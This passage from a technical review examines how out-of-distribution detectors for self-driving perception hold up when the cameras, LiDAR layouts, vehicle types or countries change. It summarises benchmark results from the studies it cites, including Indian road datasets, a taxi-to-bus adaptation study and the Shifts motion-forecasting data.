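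Camera height also affects where objects appear in the image. On a flat road, a point at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels below the horizon, where $h$ is the height of the camera. With the longer focal length, the road 50 m ahead is 60 pixels below the horizon for a camera 1.5 m up, and 120 pixels for one 3 m up. The box on that road is 12 pixels high in both cases. A network that learned to infer size from image position with the lower camera could therefore misjudge the box when the camera is higher. Relative to how far below the horizon it appears, the box is then only as tall as a 15 cm object seen from the lower camera.

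The gap between neighbouring LiDAR beams grows with distance. At 40 m, it is 28 cm for beams 0.4 degrees apart and 7 cm for beams 0.1 degrees apart. At least two of the finer beams would hit an upright object 15 cm high, but the object would fall between the coarser beams nearly half the time. It would then return no points, so it could not be detected with any out-of-distribution score.

The mounting height also changes how the LiDAR samples the road. At a height of 1.8 m, neighbouring beams separated by 0.4 degrees hit the road about 6 m apart at a distance of 40 m. At a height of 3 m, the gap is under 4 m. A LiDAR on a bus therefore records a different density of points on ordinary road than one on a car.

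A vehicle can also block its own sensors' view, which is called self-occlusion. If a LiDAR sits 30 cm above the middle of the roof on a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, the roof hides the road up to 4.5 m from the side of the car. On a bus 2.5 m wide and 3 m high, the same mounting would hide a strip 12.5 m wide. Bus makers avoid this by spreading several LiDARs around the body, so a move from car to bus usually changes the number and position of the sensors as well as their height.

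LiDARs can differ in intensity scale as well as geometry. Intensity is recorded for each point and measures how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. In *3DLabelProp*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2025) trained six segmentation networks on a German LiDAR dataset with and without intensity, then tested them on a Chinese campus, where the LiDAR had a similar angular resolution. Without intensity, all six scored higher on the campus, by 0.1 to 8.5 percentage points of mIoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes), but lower on the German dataset, by 1.5 to 6.2 points. The two datasets had similar distributions of intensity values, so a different scale is probably not the full explanation. The networks may have learned links between intensity and class that held only in the German dataset.

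A camera's processor reduces noise and adjusts the white balance and colours before the network receives the image, so two cameras with the same lens can still produce different pictures. The processor cannot recover light that the sensor did not record.

### Smog, colour and blur

Changing image quality alone can make a good OOD detector perform very badly. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) added random smog, colour shifts and blur to the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static, a benchmark that pastes unknown objects into Cityscapes street images. The streets and the pasted objects stayed the same. PEBAL, which relies on outlier exposure, was the best of the six OOD detectors tested. The table gives PEBAL's results for the original images, for each change alone and for a random mixture.

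| Change to the images | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 1.5% |
| Blur | 89.5% | 2.1% |
| Colour shift | 81.9% | 6.3% |
| Smog | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| Random mixture of all three | 57.0% | 97.2% |

Smog caused most of PEBAL's decline on the mixture. In smog alone, its AUROC was 48.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Each change had a 50% chance of affecting each image in the mixture, so about half the images contained smog. A threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels has to catch most of those in the smoggy images too, which explains the high FPR95. AP fell less, probably because PEBAL still ranked the objects in the clearer images near the top. The other five OOD detectors had higher AUROCs than PEBAL on the mixture but also did badly, with FPR95 values between about 90% and 100%.

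These results are only limited evidence that a new camera would cause problems. A change of camera is more likely to alter colour and sharpness than to have the effect of smog, which represents weather or perhaps a dirty lens. PEBAL coped fairly well with changes in colour and sharpness, although the colour shift alone quadrupled its false alarms at the same detection rate.

The mixture also reduced the network's mIoU on known classes from 87.5% to 58.8%. Some of the alarms in smog would have been useful, because the main perception output was wrong as well. Adapting the network to each incoming image recovered most of the lost performance in both out-of-distribution detection and the labelling of known classes.

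### Real camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) changed the settings of a real camera instead of adding smog or blur with software, which only approximates what a camera does. They displayed 2,000 photographs of single objects on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, varying the room lights, the shutter speed, the aperture and the ISO, which sets the sensor's sensitivity to light. This produced 202,000 images in which only the lighting and exposure had changed.

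Three common OOD detectors gave these images scores that spanned the whole range between ordinary photographs and unknown textures, so no threshold could have accepted all of them as normal and still caught the textures. Accepting them all would also have been undesirable, because some were so dark or washed out that the classifier could not recognise the object.

Baek and colleagues therefore also tested whether an OOD detector accepts the images that the classifier gets right and flags the ones it gets wrong. Maximum softmax probability, an older method, did comparatively well, while the newer ViM did badly. ViM accepted many of the images at settings where the classifier was nearly always wrong. On unknown objects, however, ViM did better than maximum softmax probability.

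An OOD detector with ViM's weakness would raise no alarm while a badly exposed camera sent the vehicle useless images. This failure differs from that of the Cityscapes version of RbA, which raised many false alarms in India. A fleet operator that chose its OOD detector only by its results on unknown objects could end up with one of the worst at detecting such images.

Adjusting the camera may take less work than adjusting the model. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, recognised 86.3% of the original photographs, but only 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken with the best manual setting. Finding that setting required labelled images, and the best setting depended on the lighting, so a vehicle could not keep one setting throughout. Nobody has shown that a setting that helps the classifier also restores the OOD scores.

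Training on digital distortions did not help a ResNet-50 handle real ones. When Baek and colleagues added aggressive digital distortions to its training, its accuracy on digitally corrupted images rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on the real captures fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. PEBAL's mild losses under artificial blur and colour shift may therefore not predict how it would perform with a second camera. The dashcam images in the Indian dataset of Laskar and colleagues come closer to testing this.

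Photographs of a screen also have limits, since a screen emits light and a real object reflects it. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor dataset that uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting but still contains no street scenes.

### LiDARs with fewer beams or another scan pattern

In the best LiDAR experiments, two sensors record the same streets at the same time. But nearly all of these experiments test object detectors, which draw boxes around known things such as cars. An object detector's AP measures how well those boxes match the labelled objects, so it is not comparable with an OOD detector's AP.

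For *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022), Richter, Faion and colleagues at Bosch drove a car with high-resolution and low-resolution LiDARs side by side on its roof for 7,800 km through 33 European cities. They trained the same object detector separately on each type of LiDAR and tested both versions on both types. They published only relative scores, which the table rescales so that the worst combination is 100. The last column gives the average number of points an object had to return before the object detector found half of such objects.

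| Trained on | Run on | Relative AP | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | High resolution | 125 | 62 |
| High resolution | Low resolution | 100 | 98 |
| Low resolution | High resolution | about 117 | 72 |
| Low resolution | Low resolution | 106 | 70 |

Moving the object detector from the better LiDAR to the cheaper one lowered its score from 125 to 100. Training it on the cheaper LiDAR raised the score only to 106. About a quarter of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar data, which retraining can fix, and the rest came from information that the cheaper LiDAR did not record. The sensors also differed in field of view and position on the roof, so resolution may not explain all of the remaining loss.

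On the worse LiDAR, the detector trained on that sensor was more likely than not to find an object that returned 80 points, while the detector moved from the better LiDAR was more likely than not to miss it. The unknown objects in the road scenes of Nekrasov and colleagues typically return only a few dozen points. Those scenes come from another sensor, so the counts are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that many small hazards lie in the range where a change of LiDAR does the most harm.

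In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) isolated resolution more strictly by keeping only every fourth beam of existing 64-beam scans from KITTI, a German driving dataset. PV-RCNN, one of nine object detectors they studied, scored an AP of 54.1% for cars on the thinned scans when trained on the full ones, and 72.7% when trained on thinned scans.

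Randomly deleting beams during the original training closed nearly all of this gap, raising the score to 71.6% without any data from the new sensor. This is close to a best case because the deletions imitated the target exactly. In a harder test between two American datasets, one of which also includes Singapore, the target LiDAR covered a different range of vertical angles. Deleting beams then raised the AP for cars from 20.4% to only 24.0%, while training on the target data gave 37.9%.

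Both studies found that more points in the target data help an object detector even when it trained on fewer. This does not show that a better LiDAR is safe for an OOD detector. An object detector can use the extra points and ignore how unusual the scan looks, but a nearest-neighbour score measures how unusual it is, so it might trigger false alarms throughout a sharper scan of a familiar street.

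A different scan pattern can reduce accuracy more than missing beams do. PandaSet, a driving dataset, contains the same scenes from a rotating 64-beam LiDAR and from a forward-facing solid-state one, which has no rotating head and spreads its points quite differently. Sanchez and colleagues tested SRU-Net, a standard segmentation network trained on a rotating LiDAR, on both. It reached an mIoU of 44.2% on the rotating LiDAR and 22.2% on the solid-state one. Halving the number of beams in data from its source dataset had lowered its mIoU by less than five points.

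Segmentation networks label every point, including road and buildings, so these results are more relevant to OOD scores than results from box detection are. With the solid-state LiDAR, two standard networks mislabelled even the road close to the vehicle. An OOD detector built on such a network would have to score ordinary road using features that no longer separate it from other things.

Sanchez and colleagues largely removed the difference by merging the latest scan with the previous 20, which made the density of the point cloud less dependent on the sensor. Their method reached 57.3% on the rotating LiDAR and 59.3% on the solid-state one. It needs no labels from the new sensor, but it processed only 0.2 scans per second on the German data, where real-time use requires 10. Merging scans also smears moving objects into trails. This is a concern for OOD detection because a tyre rolling across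 the road might leave a trail that the detector has never seen or one that resembles a known object.

### Sensor, city and weather are different problems

Eskandar and colleagues also compared changes of sensor with changes of city and weather, and the fixes had little in common. SECOND, an object detector trained on American data, detected cars in Germany with an AP of only 16.4%. Changing its anchor size, the size of the template box from which it starts each prediction, raised the AP to 66.8% without retraining. Choosing the size required labelled German scans.

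Differences in car size, the usual explanation for this gap, cannot fully account for it, because the best anchor was always smaller than the training anchor, even where the target's cars were larger. The network's features evidently transferred much better than the first score suggested. An OOD detector that used those features might have worked reasonably well in Germany even though the object detector's AP was very low. A large drop in AP is therefore weak evidence that OOD scores have become unreliable.

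On scans recorded in rain in the United States, object detectors trained in clear weather did about as well as those trained on rainy scans, and sometimes better. Training on rainy scans did not help, probably because wet scans contain less usable information. The same may be true for OOD detectors. If so, adapting one to rain might stop its false alarms without helping it find hazards.

### From taxi to bus

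The most relevant experiment for a fleet adding a new type of vehicle comes from the Japanese company TIER IV. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) uses data recorded from a self-driving taxi and a self-driving bus on urban and suburban streets in the same region of Japan. The taxi had a 128-beam LiDAR on its roof and several small ones around it. The bus had several 40-beam LiDARs and several short-range ones at its front, rear and front corners. Both datasets followed the same labelling standard, which removes a common confounder.

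An object detector trained on data from the taxi scored 53.1% mAP (AP averaged over five classes) on data from the bus, while one trained on bus data scored 62.0%. The table shows the results after Tanaka and colleagues fine-tuned the taxi detector on bus data.

| Further training of the taxi version | mAP | Buses | Bicycles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.0% |
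| 10% of the labelled bus data | 61.8% | 70.9% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| All the labelled bus data | 64.6% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 64.6% |
| Bus data with machine-made labels | 52.0% | 40.5% | 42.6% | 58.6% |

A tenth of the labels, at most about 1,300 frames, was enough to match an object detector trained from scratch on all of them. This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for anyone budgeting for a new vehicle.

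But about four fifths of the improvement came from one class, buses, while pedestrians did not improve at all. When Tanaka and colleagues added data from the bus to the taxi's training data, the AP for buses on the taxi's own test set also rose, from 49.7% to 66.4%. The data from the bus probably contained more useful examples of buses, so part of the improvement seems to come from better training data rather than from the sensor layout.

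A larger, slower model produced the machine-made labels from the unlabelled bus recordings. Training on these labels slightly improved detection of buses and trucks but worsened detection of bicycles and pedestrians, and left the object detector worse overall than before. Small objects are harder for the labelling model too, and when it misses one, the training treats that object as background.

This is a concern for anyone who plans to adapt an OOD detector the same way. A crate or a tyre on the road is small and belongs to none of the classes the labelling model was built for, so the model will usually leave it unlabelled or give it the wrong label. Fine-tuning could then teach the network to treat such objects as ordinary. This is a conjecture, because Tanaka and colleagues had no unknown objects in their test.

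### Which layers to update

The object detector that Tanaka and colleagues used has four parts. An encoder turns the points into a grid of features, a backbone and a neck extract spatial patterns from the grid, and a head predicts the boxes. They expected the encoder to need little change because it receives one merged point cloud on either vehicle, and the head to need little change because the classes and labelling rules are the same. The backbone and neck deal with viewpoint and sensor position, so those were the parts to update.

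The results agreed. A model trained on both vehicles scored 64.5% on the bus. Fine-tuning only its head lowered the score to 63.2%, fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 65.1%, and fine-tuning only the backbone and neck raised it to 65.6%. The ranking was the same on the taxi. The margin over full fine-tuning is only about half a point, and because the starting model had already been trained on both vehicles, the test doesn't show whether the same choice is best for a taxi model with a few bus labels. The 61.8% in the table came from updating the whole network.

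This "partial" fine-tuning still updates most of the network, since the backbone and neck hold 95% of the parameters by Tanaka and colleagues' count. Fine-tuning only the head, which is much smaller, did not work.

An OOD detector with a small scoring module on top of frozen features is like a network in which only the head can change. If the change of layout disturbs the frozen features, retraining the scoring module may not be enough. Updating the backbone changes the features, so every stored feature vector, density model and threshold becomes outdated. The developer has to rebuild them from ordinary recordings and check again that the detector finds unknown objects.

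### From car to drone to four-legged robot

Robotics researchers have tried far larger changes of vehicle. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) introduced a dataset with a 64-beam LiDAR on a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. The car rolls and pitches by less than 5 degrees, while the other two tilt by up to 20. At a distance of 20 m, a tilt of 20 degrees moves a point up or down by almost 7 m in the sensor's coordinates. The researchers trained 18 object detectors on the car and tested them on all three platforms. These are the results of PV-RCNN:

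| Tested on | AP seen from above | AP in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 63.3% | 56.6% |
| Drone | 60.1% | 39.7% |
| Four-legged robot | 45.2% | 22.9% |

On the drone, the object detector placed cars on the map nearly as well as before but got their height or vertical position wrong, as one would expect from a change of altitude. On the robot, close to the ground, both measures fell sharply. The three platforms made separate recordings, so some of the gap may come from differences between the scenes.

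Geometric adjustments can undo part of this. One step tilts the training scans at random, and another uses the platform's known position to level each new scan and shift it to the height of a car. With a different object detector, the two steps together raised the 3D AP from 38.0% to 41.5% on the drone and from 31.2% to 36.1% on the robot. The full method, which also aligns the features of the two platforms and trains on machine-generated labels, reached 47.8% on the drone and 45.2% on the robot.

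Levelling a scan before it reaches an OOD detector would be easy to try, because it needs no labels and the vehicle's pose is already known. But levelling cannot fill in surfaces that the lower or higher sensor did not capture.

Machine-made labels were part of a successful adaptation here, although they had failed on the bus. Tanaka and colleagues plausibly suggest that even rough labels help when the gap is very large, because they let a network find objects it was missing altogether. If the gap is small, the network already finds most objects, and errors in the labels do more harm than the labels do good. A move between two road vehicles is usually closer to the small-gap case.

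*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the RoboSense 2025 competition, which had a track based on the same dataset. Teams received labelled scans from the car and unlabelled scans, first from the drone and then from the four-legged robot. On the robot, the winning entry reached an AP of 52.9% for pedestrians, compared with 41.5% for the organisers' baseline, which already used machine-made labels. For cars, the winner reached 64.2%, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two baselines, 28.5% and 52.7%.

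Another track changed only the positions of the LiDARs on the vehicle and required a single model to work across layouts without retraining. The baseline scored 60.5% mAP and the winner 78.4%. Part of that gain may come from a better object detector overall rather than greater tolerance of new positions.

### From object detectors to OOD detectors

None of these LiDAR and platform experiments measured an OOD score, which is hard to infer from mAP. Suppose the taxi-trained object detector fails to recognise a bus through the new sensors. An OOD detector that uses the network's logits may well raise a false alarm if the network is unsure about the bus, but not if it confidently mistakes the bus for a truck. The mAP falls in both cases, so we can't tell from the 53.1% figure whether an OOD detector on that bus would raise many false alarms or none.

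Object detection results also provide little evidence about the surfaces that produce most of the points. A few extra false alarms per thousand points of road, wall or hedge could make an OOD detector unusable, but they would barely affect a test that counts boxes around cars. The closest available evidence comes from the segmentation tests of Sanchez and colleagues, where SRU-Net did badly with the solid-state LiDAR in PandaSet but only slightly worse than normal on a version of its German home data with half the beams.

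Findings about physical limits are more likely to hold on a new sensor or vehicle. If a cheaper LiDAR returns two points from a brick where the old one returned twenty-two, neither a new threshold nor more training will recover the missing points. Before moving an OOD detector, a developer can use beam spacing, focal length and mounting height to calculate how many points or pixels the smallest relevant hazard will produce at the required stopping distance. If that number is close to zero, the fleet needs another sensor or a lower speed.

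It is not yet known whether the thresholds still work with a new sensor, but a fairly simple experiment could answer this. Researchers could put known hazards on a road, record them with the old and new sensors at the same time, and count false alarms and detected hazards at the old threshold. A rough version may not need new recordings, because PandaSet already pairs two LiDARs. It also has labels for 37 classes, compared with 19 in the German dataset on which Sanchez and colleagues trained, so some of the additional classes could serve as unknown objects.

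## Camera tests in other cities and with other cameras

Camera benchmarks measure whether an OOD detector still finds unknown objects, which most of the LiDAR and vehicle experiments did not measure. Until recently, these benchmarks could not isolate the effect of moving the detector, because the streets and the unknown objects changed at the same time.

### Why older benchmarks cannot isolate a move

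Researchers usually train an OOD detector on Cityscapes and run it on a few public test sets. These are four common ones:

| Test set | Streets | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Germany, with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes | 9 types, on the road |
| Fishyscapes Static | Cityscapes images | Pasted in by software |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web images from around the world | 26 types, anywhere in the image |
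| RoadObstacle21 | Switzerland and Germany | 31 types, on the road |

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* has two tracks, RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. RoadAnomaly21 extends an older collection, RoadAnomaly. Fishyscapes includes some images from Lost and Found.

A good result on Lost and Found shows that an OOD detector can find new objects on familiar streets. In RoadAnomaly21 the streets are also unfamiliar, but the objects are much larger, covering 4.1% of the image on average, about 30 times as much as in the Fishyscapes selection from Lost and Found. A difference in scores between the two sets could therefore come from the streets or from the objects.

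*Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) attributes its method's slightly weaker result on RoadAnomaly to backgrounds that differ from Cityscapes. That may be right, but the objects also differed.

Published results can lead to opposite conclusions. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, introduced an OOD detector called UNO and compared it with others, including PEBAL. UNO's FPR95 fell from 2.7% on the Fishyscapes selection to 2.0% on RoadAnomaly21, while PEBAL's rose from 7.6% to 40.8%. Someone who read these as tests of a new place would conclude from UNO's results that foreign streets do no harm, and from PEBAL's that they are a serious problem.

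The benchmark designers mostly wanted to test new objects, so they avoided other changes where they could. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* has another 85 images of obstacles at night and in extreme weather, but its experiments exclude them because they differ too much from the training data.

### The same test images with two training sets

Laskar and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the test images fixed and changing the training set. Their benchmark, ISSU, has three parts, all from Indian roads:

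- The training set has 3,436 images, plus 762 for validation, and contains no unknown objects.
- The static test set has 980 images from the same collections as the training set.
- The dashcam test set has 1,140 labelled images from short video clips, recorded with a consumer dashcam of lower image quality.

Every test image has labels for the 19 Cityscapes classes and for unknown objects. An object counts as unknown if it belongs to none of the 19 classes, lies on the road or within 2 m of it, and could damage a vehicle or make it change course. Examples include tyres, bins, animals, rope, barricades and fruit from roadside stalls. The scoring ignores anything smaller than 7 × 7 pixels.

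Laskar and colleagues trained each OOD detector once on the Indian set and once on Cityscapes, then ran both versions on the static and dashcam test sets. The gap between the two versions on the static set shows the effect of training in another country. Comparing the static set with the dashcam set shows the effect of a cheaper camera.

The comparison between countries is much better controlled than earlier ones because the unknown objects are identical, but it has two weaknesses. Cityscapes and the Indian collections used different cameras, so part of the gap may come from the camera. The researchers also divided the Indian images by whether they contained an unknown object, not by route. Some test images may therefore show streets that also appear in the training set, which would make the versions trained in India look better than they are.

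### Results for the whole scene

These results cover every labelled pixel in the static test set. All the OOD detectors used stand-in unknown objects in training, except PixOOD and the first version of RbA. RbA, EAM, UNO and Mask2Anomaly are mask-level methods, while PixOOD scores pixels.

| OOD detector | AP, trained in India | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained in India | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
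|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA without stand-ins | 75.7% | 43.3% | 73.4% | 97.3% |
| RbA | 79.1% | 56.4% | 3.9% | 80.7% |
| EAM | 76.8% | 54.5% | 4.2% | 95.4% |
| UNO | 71.4% | 55.5% | 3.0% | 92.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 32.0% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 79.8% |
| PixOOD | 20.3% | 11.4% | 39.4% | 73.7% |

UNO had the best FPR95 of these detectors when trained on data from India, but was among the worst when trained on Cityscapes. A fleet operator testing only in its home region could not have identified the OOD detector that transfers best.

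Stand-in objects still helped after the move, but less reliably. RbA trained on Cityscapes detected 79% of the unknown pixels at a 5% false-alarm rate with stand-ins and 70% without them. When the training data came from India, stand-ins also helped RbA detect nearly all the hardest objects, which lowered its FPR95 from 73.4% to 3.9%. Most of that benefit disappeared when the training data came from Germany.

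Accepting more false alarms would not help detect the hardest objects. The Cityscapes versions of RbA and UNO find about 80% of the unknown pixels when they flag 15% of the normal ones. Laskar and colleagues found that detection barely improves beyond that point until the threshold is so low that most of the scene is flagged. In images from the version of RbA without stand-ins, they saw objects that it had missed partly or entirely. A mask-level network can produce this pattern by confidently giving a whole object a known label.

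UNO's mIoU on the known classes was 73.7% when trained on images from India and only slightly lower, at 68.1%, when trained on Cityscapes, but its FPR95 was 31 times as high with Cityscapes. An engineer who checked only the labels of cars, roads and pedestrians might have judged the Cityscapes version fit for use.

UNO looks better when the scoring counts objects instead of pixels. Its F1 score over objects was 27.8% when trained on Cityscapes and 27.7% when trained in India. The Cityscapes version's outlines covered less of each object, but fewer of them were false. RbA's F1 score fell from 20.2% to 9.6%. These scores are weak evidence that UNO transfers well, because they seem to depend heavily on the threshold that turns pixel scores into outlines. For example, a mask-level version of PEBAL scored exactly 0% in India despite an AP of 64.5%.

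### Poor light and a cheaper camera

Rain, fog or darkness can raise FPR95 almost as much as a change of country. RbA, trained on images from India, had an FPR95 of 3.4% on the daytime images of the static set and 74.4% on the 132 images taken in rain, fog or darkness. Its training set included 746 images taken in such conditions.

Poor light lowered RbA's AP only from 79.6% to 75.4%, so it probably hid a few difficult objects and left the rest of the ranking intact. But training in another country lowered the AP by 23 points, which means many more ordinary pixels outranked unknown ones.

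On the dashcam set, both training sets gave much worse results:

| OOD detector | Trained on | AP | Unknown pixels caught at 5% false alarms | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | India | 37.7% | 76.6% | 29.4% |
| RbA | Cityscapes | 24.6% | 54.4% | 91.6% |
| EAM | India | 38.7% | 84.4% | 91.4% |
| EAM | Cityscapes | 35.6% | 62.0% | 96.4% |
| UNO | India | 30.4% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| UNO | Cityscapes | 37.2% | 70.3% | 92.4% |

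Laskar and colleagues attribute the losses of the Indian versions to the lower quality of the dashcam. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the change of country, because the dashcam clips show different scenes. Unknown objects fill a smaller share of these clips, which lowers AP by itself. Poor light also affects 24% of the labelled images, compared with 13% in the static set.

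On daytime images alone, RbA's AP still fell from 79.6% on the static set to 40.8% on the dashcam set, and its FPR95 rose from 3.4% to 23.0%. Differences in lighting therefore explain little of RbA's decline. They explain more of UNO's decline, since its FPR95 on the dashcam set was 41.8% by day and 88.2% in poor light.

A fleet's OOD detector can therefore still get worse with a change of camera, even if the fleet stays in the same country. PEBAL's losses were mild under the artificial blur and colour shift described earlier, but these recordings from a second camera are less encouraging.

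### What UNO may have trained on

Laskar and colleagues conclude that all methods perform significantly worse when trained on Cityscapes, but their tables contain two exceptions. On the dashcam set, UNO's AP was higher when it was trained on Cityscapes (37.2%) than on Indian data (30.4%). Mask2Anomaly's AP on the static set was also higher with Cityscapes training, although it performed poorly with either training set.

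UNO's other measures did get worse on the dashcam set. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Cityscapes version caught 70.3% of the unknown pixels and the Indian version 84.8%. AP can rank the two versions differently because unknown objects make up only about 1.4% of the scored pixels. Even the Indian version has a precision of only about 19% at that false-alarm rate, so AP depends mostly on how the scores rank pixels at much stricter thresholds, where the Cityscapes version did better.

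One possible reason is that this version was trained on more than Cityscapes. In the original UNO paper, the network trains on Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street images from around the world. Its mIoU on Cityscapes was 83.5% or 83.7%, depending on the type of stand-ins. Laskar and colleagues quote the same range for most of their mask-level networks, which suggests but doesn't prove that this version was also trained on Vistas. They describe the training data simply as Cityscapes.

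The accuracy on Indian streets supports the same conclusion. UNO's mIoU was less than one point above RbA's when both networks were trained on data from India, but more than ten points above it when both were supposedly trained on Cityscapes. UNO uses a larger network than RbA, but size made almost no difference when the training data came from India. EAM, which ran from the same code as UNO, shows the same pattern.

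If UNO trained on Vistas, its results do not measure a move from Germany to India, and RbA's results are the better guide. UNO's FPR95 of 92.9% on the static set would then be more worrying, because training on streets from around the world would have helped the network label known classes but not catch the hardest unknown objects. Rerunning UNO with a network trained only on Cityscapes would measure how well it handles the move.

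### Looking only at the road

Laskar and colleagues also scored the same outputs on a narrower task. They counted only road pixels as normal and excluded buildings, vegetation, cars and pedestrians. The table gives the results on the static set, including those for JSR-Net, an older pixel-level method.

| OOD detector | AP, trained in India | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained in India | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
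|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 93.1% | 92.3% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| JSR-Net | 85.7% | 80.7% | 8.4% | 11.9% |
| RbA | 95.8% | 76.1% | 1.7% | 68.9% |
| UNO | 94.0% | 66.3% | 1.2% | 90.8% |

PixOOD did about equally well with either training set, including on the dashcam images, where its AP was 83.1% when trained on data from India and 84.3% when trained on Cityscapes. The camera affected it more than the country did, since its FPR95 on the dashcam images was about 10%.

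The narrower task transfers better because road surfaces look similar in Germany and India. Shopfronts, signs and dense traffic differ far more, but they cause false alarms only when the whole scene is scored. PixOOD's DINOv2 features may also help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because JSR-Net doesn't use them and its results also changed little on the static set.

Restricting the evaluation area did not fix the poor results of the mask-level methods. If a network classifies a pile of sand as road with high confidence, the threshold that flags the sand also flags much of the real road, whether or not the evaluation includes buildings.

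Part of the gain in AP arises only because unknown pixels make up a larger share of the narrower evaluation. But PixOOD's FPR95, which does not depend on that share, also improved, from 39.4% on the whole scene to 4.3% on the road, so PixOOD does perform better there.

A vehicle would still have to find the road before ignoring everything else. The benchmark used human labels for this, but a vehicle has to rely on its own network or a map. If the network labeled a barricade as a fence, the vehicle would exclude it from the road area and never check its OOD score. A fair test of the road-only approach would use the vehicle's own estimate of the road.

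### Common objects that the scoring leaves out

Auto-rickshaws are void in all these results, not only in RbA's. Banners and unknown objects more than 2 m from the road are also void. ISSU therefore does not measure one of the most likely sources of false alarms after a move to India.

Researchers could fill much of this gap with little work. The Indian collections that supplied the static set already label auto-rickshaws separately, so researchers could, without annotating anything new, report the share of auto-rickshaw pixels that each OOD detector flags.

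### Three networks on four driving datasets

A study with more places but no unknown objects suggests that distance poorly predicts how hard a move will be. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) ran three Cityscapes-trained networks on images from Germany, the United States and Israel to test whether an OOD score could identify the pixels that a network had labelled wrongly.

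The score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pixel's output lies from the typical output for its predicted class:

$$S(o) = \sqrt{(o - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma_c^{-1} (o - \mu_c)}$$

Here $o$ is the network's output for the pixel, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of the outputs for correctly labelled training pixels of class $c$. The covariance makes a deviation count less in directions where outputs normally vary a lot.

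The researchers then set a hypothetical safety requirement. After rejecting the pixels with the highest scores, the network had to have an error (100% minus its mIoU) of at most 15% while still labelling at least half of the pixels. The table shows the results for DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, the network that transferred best. AUROC here measures how well the score separates wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones.

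| Test images | mIoU | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation cities | 81.0% | 88% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 74.7% | 79% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 68.8% | 69% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 73% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 69% | 0.1% |

A2D2 failed the requirement although it comes from the same country as Cityscapes. The other two networks did worse on it and could keep less than 1% of the pixels. Henriksson and colleagues suspect the labels are the cause, because A2D2 divides some broad classes more finely, for example by giving drivable cobblestones their own class. Some of the "errors" may therefore be differences in labeling, which a fleet operator would have to resolve before concluding that the perception system had failed.

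BDD100K uses the same classes as the Cityscapes benchmark, so its labels explain less of the failure. But its cameras differ, and some do not face straight ahead. Comparing its American and Israeli images removes some of these differences. For two of the three networks, mIoU differed by less than two points between the countries, and the AUROC of all three was only 2 to 7 points lower in Israel. The properties that BDD100K's images share seem to matter more than which of the two countries they show, but this conclusion is tentative because only 362 images are from Israel.

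PSPNet had the highest mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images but did worse than the ResNet-101 network on every other dataset. With PSPNet, rejecting more pixels sometimes raised the error among those that remained, because the score rejected correctly labelled pixels before mislabelled ones.

These results are close to a best case for the score, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, between that image's lowest and highest distance. They note that this is not feasible on a vehicle. A single threshold carried over from Cityscapes would probably have done worse.

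### Predicting how traffic will move

People also drive differently from city to city. Motion-prediction networks forecast where nearby vehicles will go over the next few seconds, and a car's planning software needs a signal when those forecasts are unreliable. *Shifts* (2021) presented a dataset for testing how well unreliable forecasts can be detected, with 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. The networks train on dry-weather scenes from Moscow. The final test mixes Moscow scenes with scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan.

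The forecasts became worse in the new cities, but the networks' uncertainty hardly changed. In an ensemble of five networks, the average error of the best of up to five forecasts rose by about 30%. The uncertainty scores separated the Moscow scenes from the new ones with an AUROC of 51% to 53%, barely better than guessing. *Shifts* suggests that traffic is so unpredictable everywhere that uncertainty is high in familiar scenes too.

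Unlike the Moscow scenes, the new scenes also include rain and snow, so the test cannot show how much of the increase in error comes from the city. This makes the uncertainty scores look even worse, because they detected neither the change of city nor the change in weather.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised the AUROC on this dataset to 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Their method works without labels or knowledge of the future:

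1. Take the part of a vehicle's path that the sensors have already observed and cut it in half.
2. Feed the first half and the surrounding scene to the existing network's encoder, which stays frozen. An additional decoder, trained on the source data, predicts the second half.
3. Compare this prediction with the path the vehicle actually took, which gives a loss $L_{\text{past}}$.
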